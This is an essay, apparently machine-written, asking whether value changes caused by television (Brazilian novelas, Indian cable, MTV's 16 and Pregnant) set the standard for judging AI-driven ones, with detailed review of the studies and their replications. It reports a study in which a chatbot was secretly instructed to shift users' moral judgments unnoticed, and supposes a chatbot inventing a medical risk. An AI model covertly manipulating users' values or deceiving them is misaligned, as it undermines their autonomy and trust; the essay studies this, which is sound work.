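# Whether past value changes caused by television, radio and the press set the standard for judging those caused by AI

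## The question and the argument behind it

Television, radio and the press have changed what people value as well as what they know. Brazil is one of the best-studied cases. From the mid-1960s, the network Rede Globo spread across the country, bringing evening soap operas in which most of the leading women had no children. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, found that women in areas with Globo's signal had significantly fewer children than women in areas without it. Viewers watched for the story, and Globo wanted an audience. La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, describes the social consequences as mostly by-products.

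Suppose that, instead of a soap opera, a company gives away a chatbot as a companion and adviser, and several million women talk to it in the evenings about work, money and love. After some years they want and have fewer children than similar women who never used it. The fall in births matches the one in Brazil, and nobody at the company planned it. Many people call the Brazilian change progress. Would they say the same of this one, or would they say that the women had lost control over something that was theirs to decide? If they would judge the two cases differently, what difference between the cases justifies that?

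Favourable judgements of soap operas are easy to find. KPBS's *Soap Operas Boost Rights, Global Economist Says* (2009) reported the economist Charles Kenny's view that television brings many benefits to the developing world. In the Inter-American Development Bank's *Brazilian soap operas shown to impact social behaviors*, Alberto Chong, a co-author of the Brazilian research, recommended using television programmes to fight AIDS and promote the rights of minorities. According to MAHB, the Millennium Alliance for Humanity and the Biosphere at Stanford, economists who studied cable television in Indian villages thought its effects there were very positive. La Ferrara equates the fall in Brazilian births with the effect of 1.6 more years of education. That comparison also makes the change look good, because few people think that staying at school makes a girl lose control of her life.

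Several complaints about the chatbot apply equally to Globo. Neither the women nor Globo's viewers asked for new values, and a company made money in both cases. Hardly anyone noticed either change at the time, and in Brazil too economists found the effect only years later, in census data. Other complaints apply only to the chatbot. It had details of each woman's circumstances and replied to her. The conversations were private, so no neighbour had followed the same one and could argue about it the next morning. No scriptwriter wrote the chatbot's lines. The dispute is mainly about whether any of these differences matters morally.

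The chatbot is imaginary but plausible. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. When the chatbot pushed for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale. When it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later, these averages were 4.7 and 6.8, while ratings of the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot had barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the persuasion.

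The experiment is small. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings also tend to drift toward the middle when people simply answer a second time. The neutral cases are a poor check on this drift because they averaged near the middle of the scale, where it would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled the drift out. An opinion about nepotism is also quite different from a decision about children.

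### What the terms mean

A *value change* is a lasting shift in what people care about or think right, as distinct from a change in factual belief. A woman who used to want six children and now wants two has changed a value, whereas learning that a contraceptive is safe changes a factual belief. La Ferrara illustrates the difference with a viewer who already knows that smoking is harmful and quits because a popular television character does. She also concedes that researchers can rarely separate the two in practice, since most data show only what people did.

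The word "lasting" excludes hunger, temptation and passing moods. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort human preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values. They collect evidence that every layer shifts with age, generation and circumstance. Since everybody undergoes several value changes, a value change cannot be wrong in itself.

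A society's values can also change without it gaining a new one. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) starts from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's list of ways values change: a society may gain or drop a value, spread an existing one to different people, rank it higher or lower, apply it to new things, or change the standard for meeting it. Brazil could be an example of a changed standard. Women there may have cared about family as much as before but come to think that two children were enough to make one.

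*Disempowerment* is a loss of people's ability to steer their own lives or the culture, economy and state they live in. A man who can no longer settle a quarrel with his wife without asking a chatbot what to say has lost some of that ability. Citizens who still vote but no longer affect what their government does have lost some of it too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to humanity as a whole, when it is "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

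Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, define disempowerment for one person in one situation. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions do not fit their values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her without her noticing into ranking economic need above nature, or draft a public comment for her that fails to express what she thinks. Sharma and colleagues add that neither a change in behaviour nor the loss of a skill, such as navigating by the stars, is disempowering on its own.

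Their definition becomes hard to apply once a person's values have changed. To call a judgment inauthentic, we have to compare it with the person's values, and after a change there are two sets to choose from. The woman who now wants two children judges in line with her present values and against her former ones, and it is unclear which set counts as hers.

One solution is to look at how she got from the old values to the new. *Legitimate influence* is influence that changes people's values in an acceptable way, whatever values result. Suppose a man gives up meat after a year of arguing with his sister, whom he could contradict or avoid whenever he liked. Another man gives up meat because a sect kept him awake for a week and cut him off from his friends. Both end up with the same conviction, but most people would object only to the sect. Whether influence is intended does not determine whether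 it is legitimate. Schools teach fairness and tolerance, and health campaigns try to make smoking unattractive. Kanwal and Tran cite both as deliberate shaping of preferences that institutions regard as part of their job.

Two standards for judging a value change can lead to different conclusions. Under the *outcome standard*, a change is good if the resulting values and lives are better, so the soap operas did well if Brazilian women ended up freer and more content. Under the *process standard*, the judgment depends on how the change came about. If a ministry had secretly planted the small families in the scripts, someone who holds this standard could condemn the result even if every woman in Brazil were better off for it.

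### The argument from precedent

The *argument from precedent* is that a technological cause does not by itself make AI-driven value changes disempowering, since comparable media-driven changes were not disempowering. It has four steps.

1. Earlier media changed the values of people who had not asked for it.
2. Many people now judge many of those changes to be progress.
3. AI changes values in the same morally relevant way.
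4. So an AI-driven value change is not disempowering merely because AI caused it.

The closest published argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* restates Hanson's point that human values have changed dramatically over time without any help from AI, mostly through competition, accident and economic or technological change, and that rational reflection was not central. This supports step 1 and generalises it well beyond the media. It does not support step 2, because a long history of drift does not make the drift an improvement. Hanson himself uses this history to ask whether the human future would have matched present values even without AI.

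The conclusion does not follow from the second step, because a change can be progress and still disempower people. A benevolent hypnotist could make a whole town kinder and leave it entirely under his control. Getting from "many people judge these changes to be progress" to "these changes did not disempower anyone" requires the further premise that a change for the better takes nothing important away from the people who undergo it. Someone who holds the outcome standard may well grant this premise, but someone who holds the process standard will not, and will want a separate argument that television left its viewers in control.

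With that premise in place, the modest conclusion in step 4 needs very little historical evidence. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the view that technology-driven value changes always disempower people, and Brazil might be one. If AI works in the same morally relevant way, the result applies to AI too. Without that claim, the counterexample proves nothing about AI, because one could consistently hold that television sometimes changes values innocently and that AI never does.

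The argument does not support the much stronger conclusion that people should presume AI-driven value changes harmless until someone shows otherwise. Similarly, the fact that a drug is not a poison merely because a laboratory synthesised it is no reason to assume that all synthesised drugs are safe. To support a presumption of harmlessness, one would need to know how often media-driven changes turned out well. The argument gives only examples that people remember with approval, and radio carried war propaganda as well as drama. Even an excellent record for television would be weak evidence about AI unless the causes of that record also apply to AI. Likewise, a critic who refutes step 3 removes one defence of AI-driven changes but does not show that any of them disempowers anybody.

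### Where people part ways

Few people dispute that earlier media changed the values of people who had not asked for the change. How large these changes were, and how much they consisted of new information rather than new values, are empirical questions.

More people dispute the claim that the changes were progress. The Center for Global Development's *How Television and Radio Shows can Improve Behaviour (Economist)* (2011) quotes a remark from The Economist that a rise in divorces may please a women's activist and dismay a Catholic priest. Those who side with the priest can also argue that if television wronged people and AI resembles television, the resemblance counts against AI.

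People who put the process first don't need to settle that dispute. They grant that the new values may be better but reject the unstated premise that a change for the better leaves people in control. Their opponents, who judge by results, hardly need a precedent. They think a change should be judged by the lives it leads to and that its cause doesn't matter in itself, so they accept step 4 with or without the history of television. They would also condemn a chatbot that made women's lives worse, even if it closely resembled a soap opera.

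Most of the disagreement is about step 3. People who see AI as one more medium defend this step. They can accept that a chatbot works differently from a television, as long as the differences don't affect whether people stay in control. Which differences count depends on the standard used to judge value changes. A new technique of persuasion could be decisive if the process by which values change matters, but it is a detail if only the results do.

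Two features of chatbots come up most often. *Personalisation* means adapting what a system says to what it knows about the individual user, and *interactivity* is a medium's ability to answer the person using it. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, compare AI with books, films and advertisements, which present the same fixed ideals to everyone. They expect people to take up an ideal more readily when it arrives in a conversation that fits them. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) goes further and calls AI persuasion "qualitatively different" from propaganda and marketing. It argues that human persuaders can draw only on their own knowledge of a culture, while an AI system can search vast cultural databases for whatever will move a particular person. Both works give reasons to expect a difference, but experiments are needed to show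 how big it is in practice and whether it amounts to a different kind of influence or a stronger form of the old kind.

Another objection to step 3 is that AI can create a *feedback loop*, in which a system shapes people and they in turn reshape it. Broadcasters had a slow feedback loop through audience ratings. Chatbots can have one through training. Sharma and colleagues found that users of the chatbot Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trained its next model on these ratings would be training it to produce more such conversations. Kulveit and colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that earlier technologies still needed people to make and pass on culture, while AI may not need them.

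The remaining objection is that disempowering value changes may be harder to correct when AI causes them. Anyone in Brazil could watch the soap operas, and a bishop, a critic or a relative who disliked them could say so to people who had watched the same scenes. Fazelpour and Magnani point out that conversations with AI mostly happen in private, where others cannot challenge them in this way. A person who takes this seriously can fully accept the modest conclusion that no value change is disempowering merely because AI caused it, and still doubt that anybody would notice the disempowering changes in time.

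## How television changed views of women and family size

The argument from precedent relies on the factual claim that earlier media changed people's values, which takes some work to establish. Heavy television viewers differ from other people in income, schooling and where they live. Countries that were buying televisions were usually also building roads, clinics and schools. So when families shrink after television arrives, television may not be the cause.

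### Comparing places that got television at different times

Economists address this problem by using a *staggered rollout*, in which a medium reaches different places at different times. They compare districts that have the signal with districts that don't have it yet, which show roughly what would have happened without it.

Comparing places with and without cable television in a single year isn't enough to show cable's effect. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2007) found that Indian women in places with cable accepted wife-beating in more situations than women in places without it. Cable was probably not the cause, because it was especially common in the villages of Tamil Nadu, a southern state where women accepted beating in about three of the six situations on the questionnaire. In the three other states surveyed and in Delhi, the averages ranged from 0.9 to 1.9.

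So researchers compare changes instead. Suppose that in villages without cable the average falls from 1.5 situations to 1.4 over a year, while in villages that get cable it falls from 2.0 to 1.7. Of that drop of 0.3, about 0.1 would presumably have happened anyway, which leaves 0.2 for cable. With many villages and several years, the same calculation becomes a regression:

*a woman's answer = β × (cable in her village that year) + her usual answer + the year's general drift + chance*

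The term for a woman's usual answer accounts for everything about her and her village that stays the same, such as her religion or the distance to the nearest town. The term for the year accounts for changes shared by all the villages. β measures the remaining change associated with getting cable.

The villages may start from different levels, but the comparison is fair only if they would have changed by the same amount without cable. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody can observe how a village with cable would have changed without it. Researchers instead check whether the villages were already diverging before cable arrived. They also run placebo tests, in which they pretend that the medium arrived earlier than it did and check that no "effect" appears. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, Kahn-Lang and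 Lang argue that researchers should also explain why the places differed at the outset and why the cause of that difference would not also affect the trends. The comparison also requires that nothing else important arrive at the same time as cable. If a village gets a paved road and cable in the same year, researchers cannot tell which of them mattered.

### Cable television in rural India

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) used the Survey of Aging in Rural India, whose interviewers visited 2,700 households in 2001, 2002 and 2003, in 180 places across four states and Delhi. Each household had a member aged 50 or older, but the interviewers questioned every woman aged 15 or older. Cable arrived in 21 of the 180 places during the survey. Typically, a local entrepreneur bought a satellite dish and charged neighbours for a connection. Most people could already receive state television,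 but cable brought game shows and soap operas, many of them about rich urban families. Where cable arrived between the first two visits, the share of respondents who watched television at least once a week rose from 40 to 80 per cent.

The interviewers asked each woman whether a husband is justified in beating his wife in six situations, such as when he suspects her of being unfaithful, or when she neglects the children or cooks badly. The researchers counted how many situations each woman accepted. To measure autonomy, the interviewers asked whether she needed permission to go to the market or visit friends, whether she could keep money of her own, and who decided about her health care, large purchases and visits to relatives. Women who wanted another child also said whether they hoped for a boy. Over 60 per cent of women accepted beating in at least one situation, and 55 per cent of those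 who wanted another child wanted a son.

According to the 2007 working paper, cable lowered the number of situations in which women considered beating acceptable by 0.19, from an average of 1.6. The main estimate in the 2009 article is 0.16, equivalent to sixteen in every hundred women each accepting one fewer reason for beating. The share of women hoping for a boy fell by 12 percentage points, and women's autonomy rose by 0.19 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers vary). The villages had had cable for only six or seven months on average when the interviewers returned.

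Later writers most often repeat the comparison with schooling. A woman with one more year of education scored 0.0335 SD higher on autonomy. The estimated effect of cable, 0.19 SD, is more than five times as large, so Jensen and Oster equate cable with about 5.5 years of education, in a sample where the average woman had 3.5. The equivalent is that large mainly because schooling went with so little extra autonomy in these places. An increase of 0.19 SD is modest. If the scores followed a bell curve, it would move a woman from the middle of the ranking to a position ahead of 57 or 58 women in a hundred. The schooling figure is also only a correlation, and women with more schooling tend to come from different families.

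Cable lowered the yearly growth in a woman's number of children, including pregnancies, by 0.09, when the average growth was 0.14. A fall of nearly two thirds within months is hard to take at face value. Cable had no significant effect on whether women under 35 wanted more children. Jensen and Oster tentatively infer that women were postponing births. If so, these villages are poor evidence that television changed how many children women wanted, even if it changed their views of husbands.

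The comparison may not have been fair, because entrepreneurs took cable to places where it would be profitable. These tended to be richer and more densely populated, and a place that is getting richer may be changing in other ways too. Attitudes in the places that got cable in 2003 hardly changed between 2001 and 2002, which supports the comparison, but this evidence covers only one year and about a dozen places.

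### The reanalysis of the Indian data

Iversen and Palmer-Jones reran the study in *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India* (2014) and published a revised version of their paper, *All You Need is Cable TV?*, in 2018. They obtained mostly the same results using the original data and code, but they question what those results mean and how much can be concluded from them.

Most importantly, cable's effects differed by women's education. Among women with some schooling, cable lowered the number of accepted situations by 0.32. Among women with none (53.8 per cent of the sample), the drop was about 0.06, close to zero. The autonomy index rose by 0.051 points for women with schooling and 0.010 for women without. Lack of access to a screen can explain only part of this difference. Among unschooled women in homes without a television, 38 per cent watched every week in places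 with cable, against 7 per cent elsewhere. Cable's effect on son preference did not differ clearly between the two groups, and the 2014 report concludes that son preference "may be unrelated to cable TV".

Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found that Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the six questions about beating. Jensen and Oster's article listed a wife whose parents fail to provide the expected money or jewellery. The interviewers had replaced this question because newspapers were covering an alleged dowry murder in Tamil Nadu, and had asked instead about a wife who takes household money and misuses it or spends it on herself. Answers to the replacement question shifted strongly and clearly after cable arrived. Without that question, the overall fall in the number of situations in which women accepted beating shrinks from 0.16 to 0.11 and is only marginally significant. Cable had no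 effect on the share of women who rejected beating in every situation, so where views changed, women went from accepting more reasons for beating to accepting fewer. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones left out Tamil Nadu, no result on beating was significant, although this also removed about a quarter of the places that had gained cable.

Jensen and Oster published a formal response, which the economist Berk Özler quotes and largely supports in the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?* In it, they counted 18 possible ways to build the index of attitudes to beating and found that the effect lost its significance in only one. Özler adds that the 2014 report contained at least 54 tests on subgroups but didn't correct for the fact that, with so many tests, some will come out significant by luck, and he calls interpreting the results "reading tea leaves".

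This answers the complaint about the index well, but it answers the finding on education less well, because splitting the women by schooling was an obvious thing to do and Jensen and Oster had done it themselves. In 2007 they reported larger effects among better-educated women and warned that the result was hard to interpret, but they left it out of the journal article.

The Indian findings all depend on 21 places, a difficulty that no reply can remove. Iversen and Palmer-Jones simulated surveys of this design and found that they would usually fail to detect effects of the size reported. A statistically significant result from such a survey is more likely than usual to be a fluke or an exaggeration. The direction of the findings is believable for women with some schooling, but the reported sizes deserve little trust.

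Some of the change also appeared among women whose homes had no television. They may have watched at a neighbour's house or picked up new ideas from people who had. Iversen and Palmer-Jones raise the possibility that something other than cable was changing these villages at the same time, which would weaken the case that cable caused the change.

### Soap operas and births in Brazil

The Brazilian evidence is stronger. It covers nearly the whole country over two decades, and researchers have a good explanation of why the signal reached some areas before others. Rede Globo began broadcasting in 1965 as the favoured partner of the military government, which wanted television to unify the country and subsidised credit for buying sets. The government gave station licences to political friends, a practice that outlasted the dictatorship. In the late 1980s an elected government gave many licences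 to companies linked to congressmen, who then voted to lengthen its term. La Ferrara and colleagues argue in a 2008 version of their study that such patronage had no obvious connection with local birth rates. Globo did reach richer areas first, but comparing changes over time removes fixed differences between areas, and the researchers also allowed for changes in wealth.

Globo had a virtual monopoly on Brazilian soap operas, or *novelas*, and spent about fifteen times as much on an episode as its Mexican rival Televisa. A typical novela drew 60 to 80 million viewers. The families on screen were small partly because a plot usually followed four or five of them, and viewers would have lost track if each had more than a few children. This pattern could arise without anyone having an opinion about birth rates. The treatment of women was more deliberate. Several of Globo's writers were in political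 trouble with the regime and used their plots to promote new values, including women's emancipation at work and criticism of machismo. The effect on family size can therefore be called a by-product more accurately than the effect on the position of women.

The researchers divided Brazil into 3,659 areas. Globo's signal reached 4 of them in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. The researchers compared the average number of births across the censuses of those three years. They also used the ages of children living at home, recorded in the 1991 census, to work out when individual women had given birth. A woman living with children aged two and seven, for example, would have given birth in 1989 and 1984. For women under 25, this method gave the same number of births as the women themselves had reported in 96 per cent of cases.

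Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the published article as finding that Globo's signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the average, which implies an average of about 10 per cent. Over the 35 years from age 15 to 49, a yearly chance of 10 per cent adds up to 3.5 children. With Globo, the chance falls to 9.5 per cent and the total to 3.325, a difference of 0.175, or roughly one child fewer for every six women.

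This calculation assumes that a woman lived with the signal for all 35 years and that it affected her equally at every age. The second assumption is false. In the 2008 version, births fell by 8 per cent among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 44, with no significant change among younger women. But adding up these drops age by age still gives about 0.17. The pattern suggests that women stopped having children earlier, rather than starting later.

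The average also includes women who never saw a novela. Over the period, about 41 per cent of households owned a television. If only the women in those households watched, the effect on each of them was about 0.4 of a child. Many people watched at a neighbour's, so the true figure is probably lower. Brazil's fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, and La Ferrara and colleagues attribute only about 7 per cent of the fall in fertility to Globo. Sterilisation, the contraceptive pill and schooling also contributed.

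Poorer and less educated households responded most, the reverse of what Iversen and Palmer-Jones found in India, and it is not clear why. La Ferrara and colleagues reason that richer and better-educated people had already encountered other ways of living in print or among their acquaintances. By that reasoning, television should also have had large effects on unschooled women in India, but it did not.

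The checks supported the comparison. In the ten years before Globo reached an area, births there were not falling faster than elsewhere. They dropped when the signal arrived and stayed lower afterwards. Areas that received Globo later showed no effect before it arrived.

Children's names give some evidence on whether the stories mattered, or just having a television to watch in the evening. The researchers took a sample of 366 areas and checked whether the 20 most popular names among children born around 1994 included the name of a main character from that year's novelas. They did in 33 per cent of the areas with Globo's signal and in 8.5 per cent of those without it. The gap hardly changed after allowing for wealth, education and similar differences. Parents who name a daughter after a heroine have clearly been paying attention, but their choice doesn't show that they want a life like hers.

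Births also varied with the storylines to some extent. The fall in births was larger among women within about four years of the age of a leading female character that year, and in years after a heroine had risen in society. A steady trend such as urbanisation cannot easily explain this pattern, because the heroines' ages and fortunes went up and down from year to year. Births did not fall significantly when a rival network, SBT, arrived with imported shows, but SBT had a much smaller audience, so this is weaker evidence than the match in ages. La Ferrara and colleagues call all of this evidence on content only suggestive.

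### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

In June 2009 the American channel MTV launched *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series that followed teenage girls through late pregnancy and early motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, credited it with 24 per cent of the fall in American teenage births over the period they studied. In the published article they estimated that it reduced teenage births by 4.3 per cent.

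The series started everywhere on the same day, so Kearney and Levine could not compare places that got it earlier with places that got it later. Instead, they compared places where many teenagers watched with places where few did. Ratings for the series itself would have been misleading, because girls might have been more likely to watch where people were already thinking about teenage pregnancy. They therefore predicted its audience from how much MTV people in each television market had watched in the year before it began. Births fell faster where the predicted audience was larger.

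Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, extended the data back and found the same apparent effect on teenage births long before the first episode aired. If teenage births were already falling faster in the places that watched a lot of MTV, the fall after 2009 may just have continued that trend.

Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, answered an earlier version of this criticism. They concede that the trends diverge in the longer data, and that pretending the show launched in 2006 produces a false effect. But they see a sudden drop in 2009 that they don't see in the earlier decline, and in their own, shorter data, pretending it launched in 2008 produced no significant effect. When each television market is allowed its own curved trend, the estimated effect is smaller but still significant for three of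 the four spans of years that their critics tried, the exception being 2001 to 2012.

An estimate that depends this much on the choice of years is too fragile to serve as a precedent. Even a reliable estimate would not show whether viewers' values had changed or only their knowledge. A girl who learns from television how little a new mother sleeps may put off having children without caring about motherhood any more or less than before. The effect of the Brazilian novelas is easier to interpret as a change in values because they did not discuss family planning, and advertising contraceptives was illegal for part of the period.

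### How people described the changes, and what nobody asked

Jensen and Oster wrote that cable brought "improvements in women's status". A digest of their working paper was titled *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), and Independent Women (2007) relayed an account in the magazine Slate of television's "emancipatory effects". The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funded the reanalysis, introduces the study in *The Power of TV* by saying that cable exposes villagers to "more progressive social norms". An Oxfam blog post was titled *How Soap Operas and cable TV promote women's rights and family planning*. La Ferrara and colleagues are more reserved about smaller families, though they also hope that television can serve development policy.

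All these descriptions judge the change by its results. Jensen and Oster go furthest when they consider that women may only have learned which answers an interviewer wants to hear. They suggest that even this "still may represent progress", because people have to learn which attitude counts as correct before they change what they do. Few people would regret the loss of the belief that a woman deserves a beating for cooking badly, but whether smaller families are progress is more open to dispute.

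Such judgments also affect how autonomy is measured. A woman scores higher on the autonomy index if she makes a decision herself. But as Iversen and Palmer-Jones point out, she may decide alone because her husband takes no interest. They prefer to separate decisions about running the household from choices a woman makes for her own sake, such as how to spend her own money. Cable television had no effect on one index of this kind and a clear effect on another.

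None of the three studies measured whether viewers noticed that their values had changed, thought television was responsible, or were glad of the change. The Brazilian researchers used a census, which did not cover attitudes. The Indian interviewers asked women about their attitudes but did not record which programmes they watched or whether their husbands beat them less, and they did not interview men. Interviewing ended in 2003, at most two years or so after cable had arrived in the 21 places. It is unknown whether the new attitudes lasted, as they must by definition to count as a value change. In Brazil the change in behaviour, a lower birth rate, did last.

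There is limited evidence that some people noticed television's messages or effects. Jensen and Oster cite an ethnographer's interview with an Indian villager who complained that women had been working less since television came, and that he now often helped his wife clean the house. La Ferrara and colleagues describe a group of Brazilian women who had to assemble pictures of television families and ordinary ones. In their pictures, the television families were small, rich and happy, while the ordinary ones were poor and unhappy and had more children. The women could see the pattern in what they watched, but nobody seems to have asked whether they wanted to follow it.

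Some American teenagers said that television was influencing them. Kearney and Levine found many tweets along the lines of "watching 16 and Pregnant makes me want to take birth control". A girl who writes this knows what is influencing her and apparently doesn't mind. However, in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner found no positive link between the programme and such online activity once they included periods without new episodes. Tweets like these also leave out any viewer whose wishes changed without her noticing.

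## The view that AI is one more medium and should be judged like the others

The argument from precedent works only if AI resembles television in the ways that matter morally. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that AI belongs with the earlier media. They see a large model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, as a new way for people to use what others have already written, drawn and recorded, and they think it is a mistake to picture it as a mind in the making.

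### Large models as cultural and social technologies

In the blog post *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Shalizi (2025) calls a technology cultural if it changes how people pass culture on. Writing, printing and sound recording fit this definition, but the steam engine does not, although it transformed culture in other ways. A language model learns which words tend to follow which from enormous quantities of human text, and it uses those patterns to produce new text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants who wrote such letters, and with the workers whose ratings of earlier answers helped to train the system.

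In this account, markets, bureaucracies and elections are social technologies that condense what millions of people know or want into something others can act on. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can buy less of it without knowing that a harvest failed. Such summaries always leave something out. The price of petrol, for example, doesn't reflect the harm that carbon emissions do unless a government adds a tax. Large models leave things out too. Their makers design them to do well on average, so they are less accurate in rare or new situations than in common ones.

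Summaries can make some people richer and others poorer by leaving out information. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought grain from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain to sell the whole lot at the price of a higher grade. The farmers felt they were being robbed but struggled to explain how, because the system looked technical.

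Both works are about what AI is, and neither proposes a standard for judging the value changes it causes. Farrell and colleagues call the effects of large models a separate question. To conclude that AI should be judged like other media, one must also assume that influences which work on people in the same way deserve the same judgement. Most people would accept that premise, but things in the same category can work on people quite differently, as a novel and a blackmail letter do even though both are writing.

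Calling AI a "cultural and social technology" also doesn't settle how far the past is a guide. Farrell and Shalizi write that AI is "not just one of the social technologies of the past". The sociologist James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 article, also co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, which keeps the label but predicts that AI will make culture evolve in ways unprecedented in human history.

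Some earlier social technologies, including official statistics, have contributed to harm. Farrell and Shalizi recall that in Maoist China, provincial figures exaggerated the harvests, the central government took crops accordingly, and more than 30 million people starved. Someone who reasons that AI is probably harmless because it is like earlier social technologies is considering examples like soap operas and overlooking ones like the harvest figures. The thesis supports the more limited conclusion that people should ask of AI what they would ask of a newspaper or a ministry, instead of treating it as unprecedented.

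### The argument from repeated alarm

People who class AI with earlier media often add that the fears about it are familiar. In the eighteenth century, critics of the novel warned of a reading mania that led to recklessness and immorality. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. She compared their listening to the drinking of alcoholics. Orben (2020) collects these cases in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* and notes that many parents today would be delighted if their children swapped their phones for radio plays.

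She describes a cycle with four stages. People begin to worry about a new technology, usually on behalf of the young. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them look protective, and leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no general theory from studying the last technology, so they return to the crude question of whether the new one is bad for children. Before they get much further, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that.

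If most past alarms about new media were false, that is some evidence against the alarm about AI. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in ten past alarms was right. Before looking at evidence about AI itself, we would give the present alarm a 10 per cent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. If researchers then found something four times as likely to turn up if the alarm is right as if it is wrong, the odds would become 4 to 9, a chance of about 31 per cent. The record of past alarms gives a starting estimate, which evidence about AI should then revise. Even a 10 per cent chance may be worth acting on when much is at stake.

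The record is also less clear than the amusing examples suggest. According to Orben, panics usually end because attention moves on, and rarely because research has settled the question. A US task force named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour, although an important earlier study had found that television did not make children more aggressive. So some of these alarms are now considered false mainly because people stopped raising them. People who find them quaint today also grew up with radio and television, so they are not fully impartial.

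Most of the panics she describes were about addiction, aggression and health, and only occasionally about values. Some of the people who worried about values may have been right about the facts. A Brazilian priest who warned in 1970 that soap operas would lead to smaller families would have been correct, whether or not smaller families are anything to regret. The Chicago farmers were right too. Farrell and colleagues say it was reasonable to worry that print and television would spread misinformation and strengthen harmful cultural forces. They point out that editors, libel laws and other safeguards came about only because people worked hard for them. If alarm helped produce those safeguards, print turning out tolerably is a poor argument for staying calm about AI.

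Orben complains that the cycle wastes research and delays good policy, but she does not conclude that new technologies are safe. She thinks it is "just a matter of time" before someone invents a harmful one, if nobody has already.

### The consistency demand

A better argument for treating the media alike does not depend on the track record of earlier media. Someone who praises what soap operas did in Brazil but condemns a similar change caused by a chatbot must identify something about the chatbot's influence that the soap operas' influence lacked, and show why it matters morally. This *consistency demand* assumes that like cases deserve like treatment, but not that either change was good.

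Many common complaints about AI fail to meet it. One is about scale, but Globo's soap operas had far more viewers than the imaginary chatbot has users. Real AI systems may reach more people than any soap opera, but a larger audience increases an influence's total effect without making a harmless influence harmful. Scale does matter indirectly if it makes everyone alike, because then nobody with different values is left to disagree. Long before AI, the sociologist Max Weber feared that bureaucracy and markets would make people alike, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would instead acquaint them with other ways of life.

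The complaint that a few companies own the technology is no stronger, because Globo had a near-monopoly and ties to a military government. Farrell and colleagues worry about the centralised ownership of large models, chiefly because the owners may keep most of the economic gains, and that is a good reason to want more competition. But anyone who thinks concentrated ownership makes a change in values illegitimate must also call the change in Brazilian families' values illegitimate. The same applies to the profit motive, which also drove Globo and the cable entrepreneurs in India.

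Another complaint about AI is that nobody asked for it, but people objected to radio on similar grounds. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America wrote that "no locks will keep this intruder out", and a parenting magazine lamented that radio captured children in their own homes. Chatbot users at least start the conversation themselves. They aren't asking for new values when they do, but the same was true of a woman in São Paulo who turned on the television to see which characters would marry.

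Critics also object that chatbots make things up. Globo's writers did too, giving a false picture of Brazil by showing small families because they suited the plot. The objection still has some force, because viewers knew they were watching fiction, whereas a chatbot's inventions can pass for facts. If a woman decides against a third child because a chatbot invented a medical risk, it has deceived her in a way that no soap opera did. The objection is weaker against a chatbot that gets its facts right and still changes what she wants.

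It would be unfair to accept only objections based on features that television lacked altogether, because differences of degree can matter morally, as between a glass of wine and three bottles. A critic may therefore argue that AI does the same thing as television but far more strongly, provided she shows how much more and why that amount is too much. She may also object to a combination of features, such as a huge audience and private conversations, even if neither would be objectionable alone. Or she can make her judgments consistent by withdrawing her praise of the soap operas.

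### Whether an agent is still a medium

People who compare AI with print and television treat it as something that carries messages between people. But an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, does more than that. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues granted that future systems might be more like intelligent agents, but held that language models were no more like them than library card catalogues or the web were. Shalizi joked that fearing an uncontrollable AI was about as sensible as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

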